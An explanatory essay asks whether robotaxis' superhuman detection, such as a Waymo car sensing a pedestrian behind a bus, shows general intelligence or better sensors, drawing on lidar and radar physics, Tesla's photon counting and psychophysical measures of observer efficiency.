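# When AI Perceives What Humans Cannot: General Intelligence or Better Sensors?

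## The question, and the robotaxi that detected a pedestrian behind a bus

Machine perception is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that turns measurements from cameras, microphones, scanners and other instruments into conclusions about the world, such as that a shape is a cyclist or that a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour. For most of the field's history, engineers tried to match human perception. Some systems now surpass it. Driverless cars have located people whom no human driver could have seen from the same seat, and programs trained on medical scans find signs of disease in images that look normal to a doctor. A machine might outdo people because it is more intelligent in some broad sense, or only because it has better sensors. These two explanations lead to very different expectations about what else it can do.

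An incident in San Francisco shows how hard it can be to tell general intelligence from better sensors. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, described it in March 2026 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. A Waymo car was waiting at a red light when a bus crossed in front of it and stopped, blocking part of the lane. When the light turned green, the car began to edge around the bus, and its software detected a pedestrian on the far side. The car slowed and swung a little wider before the pedestrian came into view.

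Dolgov, who has worked on the project since 2009, did not believe the car's log of the episode when he first looked at it. The car has cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. None of these works through a bus. Radar should not pass through a large metal box, and the cameras showed only reflections and passengers in the bus windows. He suspected noise or a coincidence. He eventually found that the lidars around the edges of the car had, in his words, "bounced under the bus" and picked up a faint, very noisy reflection from the pedestrian's moving feet. That was enough for the software to register a probable person and predict what the person would do next.

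The public evidence for this is Dolgov's account and the videos he says he has shown in talks. Other Waymo executives show similar clips. Mathews (2025), in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*, reported that Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, played a video at a presentation in Las Vegas of a woman about to step around a stopped bus into a robotaxi's path. This may be the same event. Neither Dolgov nor Mathews says how often Waymo's cars detect a person behind a bus when nobody is there. That rate matters because the fleet was covering more than four million miles a week in March 2026, by Dolgov's count. Over such distances, a few false alarms will happen to come just before a real pedestrian appears, and those are the clips that people keep. Dolgov rules out luck because the lidar picked up returns from the pedestrian's feet. This is a good reason, but outsiders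 have to take it on trust. The cars also do not always detect a hidden pedestrian. Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that a car in Santa Monica that January detected a young pedestrian only as the person began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and was still moving at just under 6 mph when it made contact.

Dolgov's phrase also leaves open which path the pulses took. They may have travelled straight through the gap between the bus and the road to the pedestrian's feet and back. In that case the car had a clear line of sight to the pedestrian's shoes, and the bus hid the person only from sensors or eyes higher up. Or the pulses may have bounced off the road or the underside of the bus, and the car detected someone it had no direct line of sight to. That would be a much stranger ability, because every bounce scatters most of the light. Weak and noisy returns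 are consistent with either path.

The comparison with people depends on whether the path was direct. If it was, someone lying on the asphalt by the front bumper might also have seen the feet, at least in daylight, and easily concluded that there was a person above them. People make the same inference when they check for shoes below a changing room curtain to see if the room is free. On that account, a human driver lacks only a view from near the ground.

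### Two readings

There are two ways to interpret a story like this. On the general reading, a machine that notices what people miss and acts sensibly on it is showing early signs of general intelligence. It has begun to understand its surroundings, and its sharp perception is some of the first evidence of that understanding.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made a claim of this kind in a 2023 post on X about the company's driving software. He wrote that Tesla might have worked out "some aspects of AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and added, "The car has a mind. Not an enormous mind, but a mind nonetheless." According to Electrek's *Elon Musk says Tesla cars now have a mind*, which reproduces the post, the claim rests partly on Tesla's view that its heavy use of cameras and neural networks (programs that learn from examples) is close to the way people drive and could carry over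 to other machines, such as its Optimus robot. Electrek's reviewer, who had compared the software at the time to a 14-year-old driving for the first time, and sometimes on hard drugs, was sceptical about the AGI part but did not rule it out.

Musk was talking about driving as a whole, not about hidden pedestrians. The bus story also doesn't fit his cars well. Tesla dropped radar in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, as Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) recounts, and its robotaxis run on cameras alone. Any mind such a car might have could not consist in exotic sensing. If a camera-only car did outperform people, the main reason would have to be its processing, or that its cameras point in several directions at once and never get tired.

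Dolgov's own comments offer better support for the general-intelligence reading. He cited the bus incident as an example of the car doing things he "didn't think it was capable of doing", and he accepted Collison's description of it as emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that nobody specifically designed. But surprise is weak evidence, since a trained detector can exceed its builders' expectations simply because the training data held more regularities than anyone had thought to list.

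On the narrow reading, the car has good sensors and a well-trained detector, and nothing further needs explaining. Dolgov's wording fits this reading. He called the car's software "specialized AI in the physical world", and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes "specialized foundation models", which are large networks that learn from vast amounts of data before engineers adapt them to particular jobs. Neither phrase was meant as a judgment about general intelligence. But Waymo's executives also argue explicitly that sensing limits what intelligence can do. Thirumalai told Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that AI "can only make sense of what it sees", and that better AI cannot fully make up for poor sensors. Dolgov made the same argument in a talk at the start-up incubator Y Combinator, which CleanTechnica's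 *Waymo CEO* (2026) quotes at length. He conceded that people drive with just their eyes, so eyes must be enough to match people, but he argued that if a company wants to do far better than people, "weak sensing" will make its safety record stop improving too early.

Waymo and Tesla both have a financial stake in this, so their choice of words is weak evidence about intelligence. Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar, while Tesla's do not, and Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo recommends to the industry also favor Waymo's strengths.

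Alongside its specialised models, Waymo uses a more general one, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, which helps interpret unusual scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a crash. Waymo reports that models of this kind reason well about a scene but are too slow for real-time control and lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own, so a faster system that fuses the sensor data handles the moment-to-moment driving. Dolgov did not say which part picked out the feet. It was presumably the faster system, in which case the most general component in the car had little to do with detecting the pedestrian.

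### Narrow, general, superhuman

The disagreement is partly about words. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, did much to popularize the term "artificial general intelligence" by using it as the title of a 2005 book. He admits that it still has no agreed precise definition, but notes that biologists manage without one for "life". Narrow AI is easier to define. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) gives a practical criterion, which is that if the context or task changes a little, people will typically need to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system before it performs as well as it did. Narrow AI, then, is a system that performs well on a fixed task or family of tasks and needs human re-engineering to do others. General intelligence is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. Goertzel expects a system with this ability to handle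 situations quite unlike those its creators anticipated, and to apply what it learned on one problem to another.

Generality is a matter of degree. Goertzel argues that no real system, including a human being, has unlimited generality. Breadth can also be mistaken for generality. He classed the language models of 2023 as narrow even though they could do many things, because in his view they were limited to the kinds of task already exemplified on the internet.

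Waymo couldn't simply take the driving software that works in San Francisco and use it in London, Dolgov told Cheeky Pint. Engineers would first have to collect data, do some specialisation and validate the result. Driving on the other side of the road is fairly easy for a computer. Winter is harder, because the sensors need heating elements and cleaning systems, and the car needs better control on slippery surfaces. But the software moved to a new generation of sensors and a new vehicle with little change, and since Waymo connected it to vision-language models, Dolgov has seen strong results in new conditions from few examples or none. By Goertzel's criterion, the software is still narrow AI because it only drives, though it handles a wide range of driving tasks and needs less and less re-engineering.

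Here, "superhuman" means better than any person at a stated task under stated conditions. The car industry uses the word more loosely. Electrek cites Waymo's finding of 94% fewer serious-injury crashes over 220 million miles than human drivers would cause over the same distance, but this compares the cars with human drivers in general, not with the best of them. In the bus incident, the car did better than anyone could have done from a driver's seat, but that claim might not hold if the person were free to crouch.

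A machine can also be superhuman at one task without being generally intelligent. Computers, as Goertzel observes, have long been far better than people at multiplying large numbers. Nobody considers a calculator generally intelligent. He also expects any machine that matches people across the full range of human abilities to far exceed them in some. We would therefore expect to find superhuman skills whether a machine has general intelligence or only better sensors, so finding one does little to show which it has.

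### Where the performance came from

A better way to decide is to ask which part of the process explains the detection. The car measured something, found a signal in the measurements, and drew a conclusion from the signal. Whether it could do the same in other situations is a separate question. Sensor, extraction, inference and transfer can each be strong while the others are weak, and the detection would mean something different depending on which of them explained it.

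A sensor advantage is the part of a system's lead over people that comes from measuring something their senses do not. Night-vision goggles give a soldier this kind of advantage without making the soldier more intelligent. Dolgov's Y Combinator talk included some clear cases, which Electrek describes: a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera picked up almost nothing while the lidar clearly outlined a pedestrian at the roadside, and children chasing dogs across a pitch-black street. Anyone looking at the lidar picture could have pointed to the people in it. If the bus incident was like that, a person with the same display would have done as well as the software, and the lesson is about optics and where Waymo mounts its lidars.

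But the returns from under the bus were not clean. Dolgov's story hints that extraction, which means finding the task-relevant signal in data already collected, mattered here. He had the log and knew the sensors as well as almost anyone, yet he could not at first work out what the software had responded to, though he may just have been looking at the wrong sensor. If extraction explains the detection, the machine makes better use of the same data than people can, which makes it more than a good instrument. The ability could still be as narrow as long multiplication, since a network that has learned from enormous numbers of pedestrians might become very sensitive to the movement of feet and to nothing else.

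Inference is concluding something about the world that the signal alone does not settle. The software had to conclude that a few moving points near the ground were a person and that the person was about to walk into the lane, and the car had to give that person room. If the achievement lies in this step, the system has learned something about how people behave around buses, which is closer to what most of us would call understanding. But people find this step easy, so it cannot be the reason they couldn't match the feat. A cruder habit might also produce the same behaviour. Software that had learned that people are often near stopped buses could expect a pedestrian behind any of them, whether or not it detected feet. Waymo could check by replaying the log with the returns from under the bus deleted. The pedestrian would disappear from the software's output if the detection had depended on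 the feet, and would remain if the bus had been enough.

The last of the four, transfer, is the use of a learned ability on tasks, places or sensors other than those it was learned on. It is the only one that bears directly on general intelligence as defined above. The narrow reading would be harder to defend if the same network, with no further training, picked out a warehouse worker's boots beneath a shelf, or found the pedestrian just as well with a type of sensor it had never used. If each of those jobs took a fresh round of data collection and engineering, the narrow reading would stand, however impressive the original performance. A single incident cannot settle this, especially one in which the car was doing the job Waymo built it for, with the sensors Waymo gave it, in a city where it already worked.

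## What sensors measure that human senses do not

The sensor's contribution to a superhuman feat is the easiest part to work out, because physics determines what each instrument on a driverless car can detect. Waymo's cars have cameras, lidar, radar and microphones, and the microphones give them the smallest advantage over people. Waymo (2026) says the microphones can often detect a siren and its direction of travel before the emergency vehicle comes into view, but a driver with the window down can do the same. Lidar and radar give a much bigger advantage, because they measure things that people have no sense organ for.

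### Lidar and radar

A lidar's laser pulses are usually in the near infrared, which human eyes cannot detect. The distance to whatever reflected a pulse is

d = ct/2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300 million metres per second, and t is the delay before the reflection returns. The division by two is there because the pulse travels out and back. If a reflection arrives after 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), the light has covered 60 metres, and the object is 30 metres away. The lidar repeats this many thousands of times a second in different directions, and the results form a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made of dots. For close work, such as avoiding a car door that is opening, Waymo wants accuracy of about a centimetre. That corresponds to a delay of 67 trillionths of a second.

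People cannot time light by eye, so they judge distance by comparing the views from their two eyes and from cues such as perspective and the familiar sizes of things. Software that has only cameras must do something similar. In IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, Leaf Jiang, whose company NODAR develops a two-camera method of measuring depth, gives the example of an adult 50 metres away and a child 25 metres away. Both can fill the same part of the picture, and software that infers distance from appearance may confuse them. A lidar times the reflections of its own light, which return from the adult after 333 nanoseconds and from the child after 167.

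Because lidar emits its own light, it works as well at night as by day. But its pulses stop at anything opaque, and droplets in the air scatter them. Waymo redesigned its newest lidar partly to cope with heavy road spray and very reflective signs, which can distort the point cloud. Lidar cannot distinguish a red traffic light from a green one, so the car needs a camera for that.

Radar times reflections too, but it uses radio waves, and it can measure speed directly. When a wave bounces off a moving object, its frequency changes. This is the Doppler effect, which also makes the pitch of a siren drop as an ambulance passes. For a radar, the change in frequency is

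2v/λ,

where v is the speed at which the object approaches or recedes and λ is the wavelength. The factor of two appears because the motion shifts the wave twice, once when it reaches the object and again when it leaves. Many car radars transmit at around 77 gigahertz, or 77 billion waves a second, which gives a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres. Someone who walks towards such a radar at 1.5 metres per second raises the frequency of the echo by about 770 hertz. That is only one part in 100 million, but the radar mixes the echo with its own outgoing signal, and the difference between them is easy to measure. A camera has to compare one frame with the next to estimate the same speed.

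In this formula, the shift depends only on motion towards or away from the radar, so a pedestrian crossing at right angles to its line of sight produces almost no shift. People who step into the road in front of a car are often moving in roughly that direction.

Radar with a 3.9-millimetre wavelength works in fog because waves pass obstacles much smaller than their wavelength with little loss. Fog droplets are typically around a hundredth of a millimetre across, hundreds of times smaller than the radar wave. Visible light and lidar pulses have wavelengths shorter than the width of the droplets, so the droplets scatter them in all directions. Heavy rain weakens radar more than fog does because raindrops can be a millimetre or more across. *3DRIMR* (2021), a paper on turning radar signals into three-dimensional shapes, describes radar of this wavelength as effective in smoke, dust and dense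 fog, but also as sparse, noisy and prone to false images from stray reflections.

Radar's long wavelength, λ, also greatly limits the detail it can resolve. An antenna of width D can separate two directions only if they differ by about λ/D radians, which is just over two degrees for an antenna 10 centimetres wide. At 50 metres, two people less than about two metres apart would blur into one, whereas a person with good eyesight can make out details of a centimetre and a half. Smooth surfaces also reflect radio waves as a mirror reflects light, often away from the radar. A car with only radar could measure well how fast objects were approaching but would have little information about what they were. To recover the shapes of cars, bikes and pedestrians, Hussein, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *3D Object Reconstruction with mmWave Radars*, had to combine two radars at right angles, pool their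 data over time and train a neural network to produce the full shape.

### Tesla's "photon count"

Cameras, like eyes, measure light arriving from the scene. Darkness and glare impair both, though not always to the same degree. Tesla's cars have no lidar or radar, and the company's claim that they see better than people depends largely on how its software interprets the camera images.

Each pixel on a camera chip turns the light it collects during an exposure into electric charge, which the chip converts into a number. An image signal processor normally turns these numbers into a picture that looks right to people by balancing the colours, smoothing out noise and compressing the brightness range to 256 levels (8 bits) per colour. Tesla skips this step and feeds the raw numbers to its neural networks. It calls the numbers photon counts, though they are a noisy measure of how much light reached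 each pixel rather than a tally of individual photons.

Ten bits give 1,024 levels. Suppose a dark coat at night registers as 9 and the road behind it as 10. If the processor divides the scale into 256 equal steps, both become 2, and the outline of the coat disappears. The processor can avoid this by using more of its levels for the shadows, but that leaves fewer for the bright end, and cars near a low sun may merge into the same white as the sky. The raw values keep the detail at both ends, but only within the sensor's limits. Once a pixel has collected as much light as it can register, its raw value stays at the maximum, and any detail in that part of the scene is lost. If hardly any light arrives from the coat, finer steps only record the noise more precisely.

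For a January 2022 version of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, Tesla switched the network that detects static objects from 8-bit processed images to 10-bit photon counts. According to the release notes, reproduced in Tesla Oracle's *FSD Beta 10.9 brings improvements and paves way for further enhancements*, recall (the share of real objects that the network finds) improved by 3.9% and precision (the share of its detections that are real) improved by 1.7%. These overall gains are modest, and Tesla did not say how much of the improvement came at night or in glare, where raw values should help most.

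Tesla reported larger gains later that year. According to Not Tesla App's *FSD Beta v10.69.3.3 Release Notes*, the main object detection network also switched to photon counts. Its error in estimating the speed of crossing vehicles fell by 20%, and its precision for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, rose by 20%. But Tesla had also retrained the network on newer data, with an emphasis on low visibility, and improved its architecture. Any of these changes could have produced most of the gain.

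The recent public evidence consists mainly of pictures. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD AI Demonstrates Superhuman Vision Through Blinding Sun Glare* describes two images of the same scene that Musk posted in May 2026. One was a blur of glare, and the other, processed by Tesla's AI, clearly showed cars and lane markings. Basenor's *Tesla Photon Count Reconstruction, Explained in 5 Points* (2026) describes a similar video that Tesla posted that September. If the sharp picture is faithful, it shows that the raw data held detail that ordinary processing discards, but not that the car outperformed a driver. The blurred image represents a conventional camera's view, and a driver with sunglasses and the visor down might have seen much more. One scene is also not enough to establish how often the system detects a pedestrian in glare, or from how far away. Tesla North adds that some owners of cars with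 Tesla's older Hardware 3 computer still report trouble when the sun shines straight into the lens.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has asked for measurements as it investigates whether FSD fails to recognise when glare, fog or dust has degraded its cameras, and whether it fails to warn the driver in time. Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that direct photon counting eliminates degradation from glare. Almost a year later, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency still had no information on when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

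NHTSA followed up in July with *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter asking Tesla for a technical description of photon counting and all of its tests in reduced visibility. The agency also wanted the maximum distances at which FSD's sensors can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and an assessment of whether photon counting would have improved detection in each of the crashes under investigation. It also asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had until 12 August to reply. The detection distances would show how well the cameras cope much better than any pair of images, but outsiders may never see them. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covers an earlier presentation to the agency on the same subject.

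### Whether cameras are enough

Dolgov's warning that camera-only systems level off too early is about the final gains in reliability. In his Y Combinator talk, reported by Electrek, he described a "ladder of nines". Making a system work 90% or 99% of the time is relatively easy, but each further nine takes roughly ten times the effort of the last. A company may choose the technology that improves fastest at first, expect the improvement to continue, and hit a plateau before its cars are safe enough to drive alone. One reason to expect a plateau is that some failures happen before the software gets any data. Dolgov showed a Waymo that had caught a tree branch its wipers could not remove. The car used its other sensors to drive itself back to the depot.

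Thirumalai made a more direct argument to Axios, saying that when Waymo trained its models, visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than when engineers removed one or more of them. This is the right kind of experiment, but neither Electrek nor Axios reports Waymo figures showing where the plateau lies. It could be well above the level of a good human driver.

Tesla's case for cameras starts with cost. On the company's April 2025 earnings call, Musk guessed that a Tesla costs a fifth or a quarter as much as a Waymo (Rev, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). Cheap sensors also help Tesla collect more data. Kilian Weinberger, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out to IEEE Spectrum that Tesla can put cameras in every car it sells, and that all of those cars then collect training data. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work at the time, said in 2021 that the camera-only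 system, trained on more than 1.5 petabytes (1.5 million gigabytes) of video, significantly outperformed the older one that also used radar.

Musk has gone further, arguing that extra sensors make a car less safe. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in an August 2025 post quoted by Teslarati. He said such disagreements were why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. By February 2026, Waymo was reporting driverless operations on "an expanding network of freeways", so the disagreements cannot have made highway driving impossible.

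They are still a real engineering problem. If a radar reports a stationary obstacle at every metal bridge, software that trusts it too much will brake needlessly. But the difficulty is in combining the measurements, and we can learn little from it about what they contain. An ideal system could ignore an unhelpful sensor and perform as well as it did before. Real systems are not ideal, so Musk may be right that Tesla's software improved when it lost its radar, and Dolgov may also be right that relying on cameras lowers the best performance a system can reach.

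### Radio waves around corners

Most sensing on the road needs a clear path to the object, or at least a gap like the one under Dolgov's bus. Radar can sometimes work without one if a wall is in the right place to reflect its waves. *HoloRadar* (Lai, Lan and Zhao, 2025) describes a University of Pennsylvania system that lets a mobile robot with a single radar map corridors and locate people around a corner. A painted wall looks matt because its tiny bumps scatter light in every direction, but radar waves are much longer than the bumps, so the wall reflects them like a mirror.

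A radar signal might travel 3 metres to a wall, bounce off it and reach a hidden person 2 metres further on. The echo comes back the same way. Its delay and direction alone would place the person 5 metres away in a straight line, on the far side of the wall, just as your reflection appears to stand behind a bathroom mirror. HoloRadar's first stage is a neural network that separates the echoes by their number of bounces and estimates how far each has travelled. The second stage traces the signal's path, finds where it struck the wall, and reflects the last 2 metres back to the person's actual position. It combines the geometry of reflection with learned corrections, which keep errors from building up from one bounce to the next.

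The team collected about 28,000 scans at 32 corners in five buildings, mostly T-shaped junctions, with widths from 1.3 to 4.6 metres. HoloRadar produced clearer and more complete scenes than two neural networks that went straight from radar signal to scene without the separate mirror correction. Those networks sometimes missed the person or showed an open corridor as closed. However, the researchers placed a person behind every corner, so it is hard to judge how often the system would report someone in an empty corridor, an error that could make a car brake unnecessarily.

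The HoloRadar tests were also all indoors. Penn Engineering's *Robots That Can See Around Corners Using Radio Signals and AI* (2026) lists intersections and city streets as future work, because distances there are longer and conditions change more. HoloRadar needs suitable reflecting surfaces, and a pedestrian in an open square might have none nearby. It relies on signals that walls reflect, although Popular Science's *Radio waves could help driverless cars see around corners* describes the robot as detecting people through walls.

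Other groups have worked on street scenes and longer distances. *Seeing Around Street Corners* (2019) used Doppler radar to detect and track hidden objects, a more modest goal than reconstructing the whole scene. *X-band Radar Non-Line-of-Sight Imaging* (2026) used longer radio waves, which give even less detail, and a neural method to reconstruct hidden objects up to 40 metres away with a prototype. In 2019, according to Popular Science, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology instead used a camera on top of a car to look for the shadows of vehicles approaching around a corner. A sharp-eyed driver might have noticed some of those shadows, but no one can see the radio echoes that the two radar systems detect.

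Haowen Lai, one of HoloRadar's developers, compares the system to the mirrors that help drivers at blind junctions. The comparison suits the sensor, but a roadside mirror gives drivers a picture they can easily read. HoloRadar starts with overlapping echoes, and sorting them out is much of its achievement.

### What software cannot add

A theorem of information theory gives a precise form to Thirumalai's remark that AI can only make sense of what it sees. Let X be the fact in question, such as where a pedestrian is standing. Let Y be the sensor's measurement, and Z anything that software computes from Y alone. The data processing inequality is

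I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Mutual information, I, is the average amount, in bits, by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Software can preserve or lose information that a measurement carries about the scene, but it cannot add any.

Suppose a pedestrian is equally likely to be in any of four places, two on the left of a street and two on the right. Identifying the right place takes two bits of information. A sensor that registers only the side of the street supplies one bit, so even a sophisticated program can only guess between the two remaining places, and it will be correct half the time.

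Now suppose that nine out of ten pedestrians on each side stand at the crossing and the tenth stands by a hedge. The program has learned this from past data. The sensor still supplies only one bit, but this prior knowledge lets the program guess "at the crossing" and be right 90% of the time. The program will misplace every pedestrian who is standing by the hedge, because the sensor gives the same reading for both positions.

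Tesla therefore has a sound reason to use raw camera values. The processor computes its 8-bit picture from them, so the picture can't contain more information about the road and will usually contain less. By the same theorem, no network can recover from the camera data what a saturated pixel did not record. If a network turns glare into a sharp picture, some of the detail may come from the measurement and some from what the network learned in training about how roads usually look, and the two can be hard to tell apart by eye.

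A lidar helps because it supplies a second measurement, and two measurements together carry at least as much information about the scene as either does alone. A map can help in the same way because it records earlier measurements of the same street. Waymo treats its detailed street maps as another input, like its sensors. Software still has plenty to do under the theorem. The position of a person around the corner is implicit in HoloRadar's echoes before any network processes them, but the robot can't use it until software extracts it.

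None of these physical advantages requires intelligence. One common type of smoke detector shines a light inside a dark chamber, with a light sensor placed outside the beam. When smoke enters, its particles scatter some of the light onto the sensor, which triggers the alarm. The detector works while everyone in the house is asleep, and it can respond to smoke too thin for anyone to notice. It is superhuman at that one task under those conditions, but it doesn't learn or reason, and it sounds the same alarm for burnt toast as for a house fire. If a robotaxi detects a pedestrian on a pitch-black street only because its lidar emits its own light, it has the same kind of advantage over a human driver, and a claim that the car is intelligent needs other evidence.

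## Separating a better sensor from better use of its data

A car with lidar has more information about a dark street than a human driver has, but it might still use that information poorly. Researchers can measure the information and its use separately with methods from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures perception. They test how reliably an observer, human or machine, tells a signal from noise, and compare the result with the best that any observer could do with the same data.

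### Sensitivity

Suppose an observer has to decide, over and over, whether a noisy picture contains a pedestrian. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, assumes that each picture gives the observer some amount of evidence. Noise makes the amount vary, so even an empty street sometimes produces a high value. When a pedestrian is there, the whole spread of values shifts upwards. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the size of that shift in units of the noise:

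d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ,

where μ₁ is the average evidence with a pedestrian, μ₀ is the average without one, and σ is the standard deviation, or typical spread, around each average. An observer with a d′ of 0 can only guess. If half the pictures contain a pedestrian and the observer favours neither answer, a d′ of 1 gives 69% correct answers and a d′ of 3 gives 93%.

Experimenters can't look at the evidence directly, so they calculate d′ from the hit rate H, which is the share of real pedestrians that the observer reports, and the false alarm rate F, which is the share of empty pictures in which the observer reports one:

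d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Both rates are necessary because software that reported a pedestrian behind every bus would never miss one but would have no sensitivity.

The formula also separates sensitivity from bias, the tendency to prefer one answer, which can be extreme in AI models. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, had 1,250 people and three Google models search the same set of computer-generated images for a plain yellow square or cube. With 255 textured distractors, the models almost never reported a target that wasn't there but missed about half of the real ones, so they were wrong about a quarter of the time. If their false alarm rate was 1%, their d′ was 2.3, and an observer with that sensitivity and no bias would have been wrong only 12% of the time.

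A similar bias can hide an almost complete lack of sensitivity. *FriendBench* (2026) tests whether people and models can tell from video, audio or text if two people know each other. One model working from text identified 8.3% of the pairs who knew each other. Its bias score implies that it also labelled about 8% of the pairs of strangers as acquainted, so its d′ was close to zero.

### The ideal observer and efficiency

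An ideal observer is a theoretical decision-maker that makes the best possible use of the data it has. For a known signal in noise with known statistics, its method is simple. As *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* explains, it multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. The weights are

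w = Σ⁻¹s,

where s is the signal's brightness at each pixel and Σ describes how noisy the pixels are and how far their noise varies together. If the noise in each pixel is independent, a pixel gets more weight where the signal is strong and the noise is weak.

Efficiency compares a real observer with this ideal:

efficiency = (d′ of the observer / d′ of the ideal observer)².

Squaring the ratio of the observer's d′ to the ideal d′ gives the share of the information that the observer uses. Suppose a signal brightens each of 100 pixels by a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, and the noise is independent in each pixel. Combining n pixels raises d′ in proportion to √n, so the ideal observer reaches 0.2 × √100 = 2. An observer who uses only 25 of the pixels reaches 0.2 × √25 = 1. That is half the ideal d′, so the efficiency is 0.25, the same as the share of pixels used. *Discrimination tasks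 in simulated low-dose CT noise* accordingly treats efficiency as the fraction of task-relevant information that an observer accesses. Efficiency cannot exceed 1, because software cannot add information to a measurement.

The invented numbers below illustrate how a machine can have a better sensor than a person but use data less efficiently. The machine looks for pedestrians on a dark street, once with lidar and once with a camera, and a person does the same task using the camera's pictures.

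| Observer and data | Ideal d′ | Achieved d′ | Efficiency | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine with lidar | 4 | 3 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Machine with camera | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 66% |
| Person with camera | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 67% |

With lidar, the machine is more than three times as sensitive as the person, yet it uses its data less well. Its lead is the product of two factors:

3/0.9 = (4/1) × √(0.56/0.81) ≈ 4 × 0.83 ≈ 3.3.

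The lidar alone would make the machine four times as sensitive as the person, but the machine uses its data less efficiently than the person does, which reduces that advantage by a sixth. On the same camera pictures, the machine does slightly worse than the person, so its lead comes entirely from the sensor. Anyone who compared only the machine's 93% with the person's 67% might credit the software instead.

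A further test would be to show the person the lidar data, but the result would depend on how engineers turned the data into a picture. *The effect of multispectral image fusion enhancement on human efficiency* measured how well people could tell which of eight ways a C-shaped ring was facing, using either images from a single band of the spectrum or images that software had fused from more than one band. The study concluded that designers cannot assume fusion will always achieve its goals. So if someone performs poorly with lidar data, the display may be the cause.

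### Searching simulated scans

*Foveated Model Observers for Visual Search in 3D Medical Images* (Lago, Abbey and Eckstein, 2020) measured people's efficiency at searching simulated scans. Each scan was a stack of 100 slices of random noise. Half of the scans contained a signal, either a tiny sphere resembling a microcalcification (a speck of calcium) or a larger, soft-edged blob resembling a mass. Thirteen university students took part in two experiments. They could scroll through the slices for as long as they liked before answering, and then learned whether they were right.

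The team calculated efficiency from contrast, or how strongly the signal stood out from the background. They divided the contrast the ideal observer needed to match the students' accuracy by the contrast the students needed, then squared the result. For example, if the ideal observer needed a contrast of 0.30 and the students needed 0.45, the students' efficiency would be (0.30/0.45)² = 0.44. Average human efficiencies ranged from 0.37 to 0.83, and those of the mathematical models the team tested ranged from 0.48 to 0.96. These models were formulas for weighting pixels, and some imitated features of human vision. They were not trained neural networks, so the figures don't show how a modern AI system would compare.

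The students had particular trouble searching. When a marker showed them where the signal might be, their accuracy was 32 percentage points higher for the small sphere than for the blob, but the difference was no longer significant when they had to search the whole stack. Eye tracking showed that when they missed the sphere, it was usually because they had never looked directly at it. They were also worse at finding it in a full stack than in a single slice, although the stack contained more information and the ideal observer did better with the stack. A program that examined every point of every slice could beat them without a better sensor or any deeper understanding of the images.

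### When nobody knows the ideal

Lago and colleagues could calculate the ideal because they had generated the noise themselves. To do the same for the bus incident, an engineer would need to know the probability of every possible pattern of lidar returns, both with a pedestrian behind the bus and without one. Nobody knows those probabilities. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, explain that ideal observers have usually relied on unrealistically simple models of how images arise, because realistic ones were not available.

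There are exceptions for narrow tasks. *Optimal speed estimation in natural image movies predicts human performance* describes an ideal observer that estimates speed from short films of natural scenes, taking into account the eye's optics and light receptors. Human performance paralleled the ideal observer's. But estimating the speed of a moving image is much simpler than deciding whether a street contains a pedestrian.

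For harder tasks, a trained neural network can stand in for the ideal observer. In *Models optimized for real-world tasks*, Saddler and McDermott (2024) trained networks to locate sounds and recognise voices and words from simulated signals from the ear to the brain. They then retrained the networks on signals with less precise timing. At the lowest precision, accuracy fell by 10.5 percentage points for voices but only 2.1 points for words. Engineers could use the same method to find out what a car's lidar contributes, by training one set of networks with it and another without. But Saddler and McDermott note that training doesn't guarantee the best solution.

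Zhu and Baldwin (2026) checked their networks on a task with a known ideal strategy in *Identification of letters distorted by physiologically-inspired spatial scrambling*. Twenty people and a range of networks had to identify one of four letters in visual noise. The ideal strategy is to compare the picture with a template of each letter, and the networks they had designed for the task did about as well as that strategy. Zhu and Baldwin then used networks as the benchmark for two kinds of scrambled letter, for which nobody has worked out the ideal strategy.

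People tolerated 51% as much noise as the networks did on average, but only 13% and 9% as much of the two kinds of scrambling. Compared with the best network for each task, the human figures fell to 29%, 10% and 7%. These are plain ratios; squaring the 51% for noise, as in the formula above, would give an efficiency of about 26%.

An imperfect benchmark makes people look more efficient than they are, because a true ideal observer would do at least as well as the best network. Zhu and Baldwin's figures for scrambled letters are therefore upper limits, which a better network could lower. Yuille and Kersten point out that people still outperform the trained networks on many tasks. In those cases the formula would give people an efficiency above 1, which is impossible with a true ideal observer, so the network is a poor substitute for one.

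### Performance and competence

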